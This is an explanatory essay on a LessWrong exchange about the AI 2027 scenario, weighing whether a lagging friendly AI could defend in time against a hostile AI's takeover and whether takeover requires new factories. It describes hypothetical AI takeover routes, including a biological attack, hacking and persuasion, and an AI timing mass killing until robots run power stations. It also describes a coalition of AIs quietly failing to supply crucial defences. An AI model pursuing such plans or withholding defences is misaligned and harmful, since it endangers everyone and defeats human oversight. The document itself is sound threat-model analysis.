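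In the LessWrong discussion *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), Kokotajlo agrees that a friendly AI of similar strength could prepare defences against any particular attack. But he expects power to be too concentrated by then for such a rival to exist, and fears that a friendly AI six months behind would lose. Forethought's Tom Davidson replies that a six-month lag seems tolerable when both physical infrastructure and an AI takeover take several years.

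Davidson's point holds if

lag + time to build the defence < time to prepare the attack

Suppose the attack depends on factories that take 24 months to build, and the filters that protect against it take 12 months. A defender who starts six months late will finish in month 18, six months before the factories are ready. If the attack needs only three months in an existing laboratory, the same filters will arrive 15 months too late. The defender would have had to start before anyone knew of the attack, which is possible with filters because they protect against many diseases.

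The inequality also assumes that someone is trying to build the defence. In the same discussion, Abram Demski objects that in *AI 2027* all the best AIs belong to one coalition, so they could fail to develop a crucial defence or supply a poor version of it. Davidson thinks people might notice if an AI missed ideas that human experts had found, but Kokotajlo doubts that people could agree on what the omission meant. Kokotajlo concedes that real events would probably be messier than the scenario's quick, clean attack, and that defenders would have more room if powerful AI arrived later than 2027.

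### Whether a takeover needs new factories

Forethought claims that, other things equal, faster industrial growth would let AI overthrow humanity sooner, because many routes to a takeover depend on new infrastructure under the AI's control. The claim is sound for those routes, though faster growth would also bring defences sooner if anyone was free to build them. Slower construction would delay such a takeover, and unexplained building might give people some warning.

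An AI that could win with existing weapons, laboratories and computers would not have to wait for construction. Hacking and persuasion need no new factories, and even the biological attack in *AI 2027* does not obviously need a million robots a month. Slow construction would therefore offer little protection against such an AI, and Davidson's six months could be far too long. Some waits would remain, because a new weapon may need physical tests that also take a minimum amount of time.

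The AI might still want factories for what comes afterwards. Alexander writes that a hostile AI would want its own industrial base so that it could kill everyone "without the lights going out". Until robots can run the power stations and replace broken chips, the AI depends on people to do it. This gives an AI with long-term goals a strong reason to wait. An AI whose goal ends in 18 months has much less reason to wait, because it needs the existing power stations only until then.
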